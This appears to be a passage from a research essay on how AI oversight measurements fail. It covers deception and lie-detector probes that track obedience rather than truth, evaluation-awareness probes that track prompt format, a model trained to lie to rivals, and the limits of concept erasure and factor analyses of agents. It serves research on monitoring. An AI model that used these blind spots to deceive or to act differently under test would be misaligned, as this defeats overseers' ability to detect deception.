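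(1 + r)/√(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2)

The table adds a second probe that counts disobedience twice.

| Correlation of deception and disobedience | Probe reading A + B | Probe reading A + 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| −0.9 | 0.22 | −0.68 |

If the test data resemble the training data, as in the first row, both probes look excellent. Both do much worse if the concepts are uncorrelated in deployment. If deceptive models mostly obey, for example because someone has told them to lie, the second probe scores deception lower than honesty.

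### Lie detectors

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this problem in eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They had language models answer the same questions both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

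At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the character prompt. Three further tests reversed correlations that are common in training data. In these tests, the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted a character's private belief, or broke an instruction. For example, one instruction required the answer to 7 + 6 to be in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

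The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with some of the older probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Truth unlikely | Truth against character's belief | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
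| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the older probes in the table do well in the first column and fall below chance in the last. When truth and obedience are exact opposites, a probe that measures truth plus w times obedience equals (1 − w) times truth. We would therefore expect probes that give obedience more weight than truth (w > 1) to score below chance.

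The new probe was trained on simple statements and on questions with prompts that required a wrong answer. That training separated truth from both likelihood and obedience, so the probe's perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 with the shared prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. But other confounding concepts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed tests but scored only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

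Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should flag. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on human-like misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, translations of deceptive lines, and lines from characters, such as a medieval peasant, who say false things without meaning to mislead. The probes often flagged these texts, which the paper counts as false alarms. But von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a medieval physician character's false claims, because they can misinform users whatever the model's reason for making them. No probe can meet both standards, so anyone who claims to detect deception should specify whether they mean false statements or an intent to mislead.

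#### When the training labels are identical

Confounding is worst when two concepts agree on every training example. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. An overseer could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

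In conversations with an ally, the true number is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so we can't tell from the training labels which of the two the probe reads. With a rival, the two labels are opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the truth scores 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth. They had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. Their score does show that the truth was still readable from the activations, which is less surprising given that the prompt states the number.

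Jayabahu also found that a perfect validation score was not enough to decide which probe to trust. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both 100 per cent accurate on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. The evaluations are typically benchmark questions with a fixed layout, and the ordinary prompts are casual requests, so being an evaluation is almost perfectly correlated with having a fixed layout.

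*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates evaluation context from prompt format by rewriting chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and by adding informal prompts from a test of dialogue reasoning. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluations.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Informal evaluation prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests in benchmark format |
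|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe clearly responded to format. Making chat requests sound academic, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on it.

The second probe is better, but it may not detect evaluations in general. Both kinds of deployment prompt came from the same collection of chats, so the probe could have learned what people in that collection ask about. AdvBench and HarmBench are also evaluations, made up of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, but neither probe flagged any of their prompts.

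A different approach is to use pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in the wording that suggests a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. But *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) placed identical tasks in several test-like and several ordinary framings, and found that the probe's direction depended on the framing. It also found that a direction designed to contain no information about evaluation still achieved a large share of the scores published in earlier studies. Researchers who use such pairs should therefore vary the framing.

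### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have a standard test for this kind of problem. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and should not measure a different trait by mistake (discriminant validity). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, which should not measure anxiety.

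Scores for depression and anxiety can correlate and still have discriminant validity. Klein (2026) explains in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that measures of related traits may correlate, but a score for one trait should not depend on the other when the first stays the same. Two oblique axes can pass this test, while an axis that whitening has made uncorrelated with its neighbour can fail it because it subtracts some of the other concept.

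Campbell and Fiske's method compares several traits, each measured in several ways. A researcher could apply it to probes by training a deception probe and a disobedience probe on role-play, then training a second pair on factual questions. If the two deception probes correlated at 0.5, while the deception and disobedience probes trained on role-play correlated at 0.8, the scores would depend more on the training data than on the concept each probe is named after.

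In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlate 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. The paper takes this as a sign that they share an underlying direction. If so, none of them supports a claim about forgery in particular. There is no agreed correlation at which discriminant validity fails, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity* points out, so any cutoff needs a justification.

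#### Changing one concept and keeping the other

Researchers can test discriminant validity more directly in text by editing it. Klein trained probes on data in which a target concept and a second concept agreed 90 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.8, and then edited texts to change only the second concept. For example, an edit might turn praise for a restaurant's food into criticism but leave the comments about service unchanged.

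The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, using only probes whose AUROC is statistically equivalent to that of the best probe. The last column gives the change in score as a percentage of the average gap between texts with and without the target.

| Target | Second concept | Best AUROC | Effect of changing only the second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 0.966 | 54 to 83% |
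| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 9 to 42% |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993 | 11 to 22% |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992 | 3 to 12% |

AUROC can miss such large differences because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose both concepts are 0 or 1, and a probe outputs the target concept plus half of the second concept. Texts that contain the target concept then score 1 or 1.5, and the others score 0 or 0.5. The AUROC is perfect even though changing the second concept changes the score by 0.5.

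Convergent evidence doesn't reveal the problem either, because all the leading probes for service responded strongly when Klein changed the sentiment about service. A confounding concept also need not be naturally related to the target. Positive and negative reviews use the first person about equally often, but the probes relied on first-person wording once the training data made it predictive.

Balancing the training data mostly removed the effects of gender, first person and negation. Food sentiment still shifted some service scores by up to 28 per cent, which Klein attributes partly to the model representing food and service sentiment along similar directions. Balancing the data therefore removes one cause of the overlap but may leave these similar directions in place.

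Developers without edited texts can choose the probe that best recognises the target in texts where its usual correlation with the second concept is reversed. For occupation, this reduced the effect of gender from 22 to 13 per cent. When the candidates included probes with gender erased, the effect fell to 3 per cent and AUROC fell by only 0.002.

The figures depend on whether each edit changed only one concept. Two language models checked the edits and accepted only 41 per cent of those for food, and they often disagreed. Still, the test is much closer to the evidence an oversight claim requires than another AUROC on similar data would be.

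### What concept erasure removes

Concept erasure changes activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them linearly. A developer might use it to remove gender from a hiring model, or to study how a model behaves without a representation of being tested. LEACE, a widely used method, does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives its formula:

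h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. The method subtracts μ from the activations, whitens the result and uses P to extract the component along the one direction that covaries with a yes-or-no concept. It then undoes the whitening and subtracts that component from the original activations. P is a perpendicular projection only in the whitened space.

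Suppose the activations are (A, B), where A and B have averages of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, B), from which a linear probe can still predict A with a correlation of 0.8. LEACE instead subtracts A times (1, 0.8), which leaves (0, B − 0.8A), and this is uncorrelated with A. An orthogonal projection that removes the direction (1, 0.8) would also hide A from a linear probe, but the average squared change to the activations would be 1.78, compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

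Erasing A also damages B. Write B as rA + √(1 − r²)R, where R is the part of B uncorrelated with A and has variance 1. Any score s that is uncorrelated with A satisfies

corr(s, B) = √(1 − r²) × corr(s, R)

so its correlation with B can't exceed √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8 the limit is 0.6. After perfect linear erasure, this limit applies to every linear reading, however good the method.

In 2022, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues argued that probing classifiers are unreliable for removing concepts. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), Guerner, Liu and colleagues adapt one of Kumar's examples to a language in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Each verb has only one possible number, so removing all information about number also removes the information about which verb it is. Guerner and colleagues suggest judging erasure on artificial combinations of activations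 in which number and verb vary independently. By that standard, removing only the axis for number would succeed.

#### Preserving a chosen concept

A newer method, SPLINCE, erases one concept while protecting another. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states its two conditions. Let g_A and g_B be the covariances of the activations with the two concepts, and let P now be the matrix that edits the activations. Then

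P g_A = 0 and P g_B = g_B

The edited activations no longer covary with A, but their covariance with B is unchanged. The table compares the methods in the example with a correlation of 0.8.

| Method | Edited activations | Best linear correlation with A | Best linear correlation with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A's coordinate | (0, B) | 0.8 | 1 |
| LEACE | (0, B − 0.8A) | 0 | 0.6 |
| SPLINCE | (0.8, 1) × (B − 0.8A)/0.36 | 0 | 0.6 |

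SPLINCE preserves the covariance with B by magnifying the remaining signal for B about 2.8 times. This can help if a later part of the network depends on the signal having its original strength, but it does not restore the lost information. Any claim that erasure preserved a concept should therefore be reported with the correlation as well as the covariance.

The limit also helps interpret tests of erasure. *MANCE* (2026) erases the attribute "male" from representations of celebrity photographs and checks separately whether weakly and strongly related attributes survive. "Male" correlates most strongly with "wearing lipstick", at about 0.78 in absolute value. After perfect linear erasure of "male", a linear reading of lipstick could correlate at most 0.63 with its label. A drop to 0.63 is therefore unavoidable, and only a further drop indicates a crude method.

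#### Information that remains

LEACE can also remove less than people expect. In the example, B − 0.8A is uncorrelated with A, but when B is fixed, it varies only with A, so anyone who knows B can recover A exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this kind of leakage by imposing the erasure condition separately for each value of the task label.

Non-linear classifiers can also recover information that LEACE leaves behind, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates. Suppose a coordinate is 3 or −3 equally often when a concept is present, and 1 or −1 equally often when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, but a non-linear classifier can still identify the concept every time from the coordinate's absolute value.

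The claim "We erased the concept" is therefore too vague. It should specify which readers can no longer detect the concept, on what data, and how well they can still detect correlated concepts. Otherwise, if a model behaves differently after researchers erase evaluation awareness, the cause could be that the erasure also removed information about the multiple-choice format.

### Factor analyses of AI models

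Overseers also compare models by their typical behaviour. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of AI agents at work, covering 80 models. They kept 79 features that were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different between models. They factor-analysed the 31 features describing actions and the 48 describing language separately, each with varimax rotation. The action features produced two factors, called planful and deliberate, and the language features produced four, called talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

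The paper does not report an oblique rotation, but its loadings suggest that planning and deliberation are correlated. All 31 action features have loadings of the same sign on both factors.

| Share of an agent's recorded behaviour | Loading on planful | Loading on deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.95 |

These loadings imply that the shares of planning and reasoning have a correlation of 0.78 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.95 = 0.74 across models. But the factor scores have a correlation of only about 0.05 across the 78 models in the published table. A reader who sees only those scores would wrongly conclude that models that plan a lot are no more likely than others to reason a lot.

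This affects judgements about particular models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.98 on planful and −1.07 on deliberate. Judging by the deliberate score alone, it seems to reason far less than most models. But the loadings predict a share of reasoning only about 0.4 standard deviations below average, because the high planful score offsets much of the low deliberate score.

Some of the link between planning and reasoning may come from how they were measured. A language model labelled each step, and agents that write more about what they are doing give it more to label. The model's labels agreed poorly with a human's on 56 steps, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. Campbell and Fiske's approach would require a second way of measuring both traits.

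Varimax could not force traits from the two separate analyses to be uncorrelated, and some correlate strongly. Deliberate correlates at about 0.60 with talkative, and planful at about −0.50 with responsible. Newer models tend to be more planful (0.42) and less responsible (−0.68), and this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.29 between the two traits. The correlation might therefore be weaker among models from a single year. The trait names can also mislead, since "responsible" measures the use of words such as "we", "you" and "please".

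Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with personality questionnaires the models had answered. The energetic factor had a correlation of only 0.07 with extraversion, and no matching pair of traits correlated significantly. They conclude that what models report about themselves has little to do with how they act. The result could also arise if the paired traits have similar names but measure different things. An agent scores high on energetic by writing phrases such as "let me check", which is a narrow form of extraversion.

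#### Benchmark skills

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. They assumed that the factors were uncorrelated and found eight, which they call skills.

They tested the solution by leaving out benchmarks, which turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees, or 30 per cent of the models, which turned them by less than 14 degrees. But they rotated one solution to match the other as closely as possible before comparing the two, and the angles measure differences between the spaces that the factors span. Correlated and uncorrelated factors can span the same space, so this stability is not evidence that the skills are independent.

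Maimon and colleagues cite earlier work that found a dominant general factor in benchmark scores. An orthogonal rotation can hide such a factor, as varimax did in the four-test example. An oblique rotation could show how much of it remains.

This matters most for claims that a model's ethics are separate from its general ability. One of the eight skills is a factor called "social and ethical judgment". Its highest loading is only 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it explains 14 per cent of the variance in that test. The loading for general knowledge questions is almost as high, at 0.33. An overseer shouldn't conclude from such a factor that a model has good ethical judgment, or that its judgment is independent of its knowledge.

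### Auditing with persona vectors

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) starts from named traits instead of looking for factors. It extracts persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classifies a trait as natural if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little, steerable if the trait starts lower and steering increases it, and intractable otherwise.

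All nine traits for agents, including resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both models. These may not be nine separate findings, because the judge could have given high scores on all nine to the same helpful manner. To find out, researchers would need to know whether the judge could rate an answer as resourceful but unethical. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, one of the models being audited.

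To examine how traits combine, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. In 64 of the 171 pairs, both traits remained strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points out of 100. All 40 of these failures involved two steerable traits.

The results show that an auditor can't predict how a combination of traits will behave from tests of single traits. They are weaker evidence that particular traits conflict. Zeng and colleagues used both vectors at full strength, and the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either one. Some combinations may have failed because the total change was too large, regardless of which traits were combined. The study did not include random vectors of the same length, which would have helped to distinguish this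 effect from a conflict between traits.

An auditor could apply Campbell and Fiske's idea by steering one trait at a time and scoring all 19 traits after each change, preferably with two different judges. If the optimism vector raised agreeableness as much as optimism, the auditor would have no basis for treating them as separate traits.
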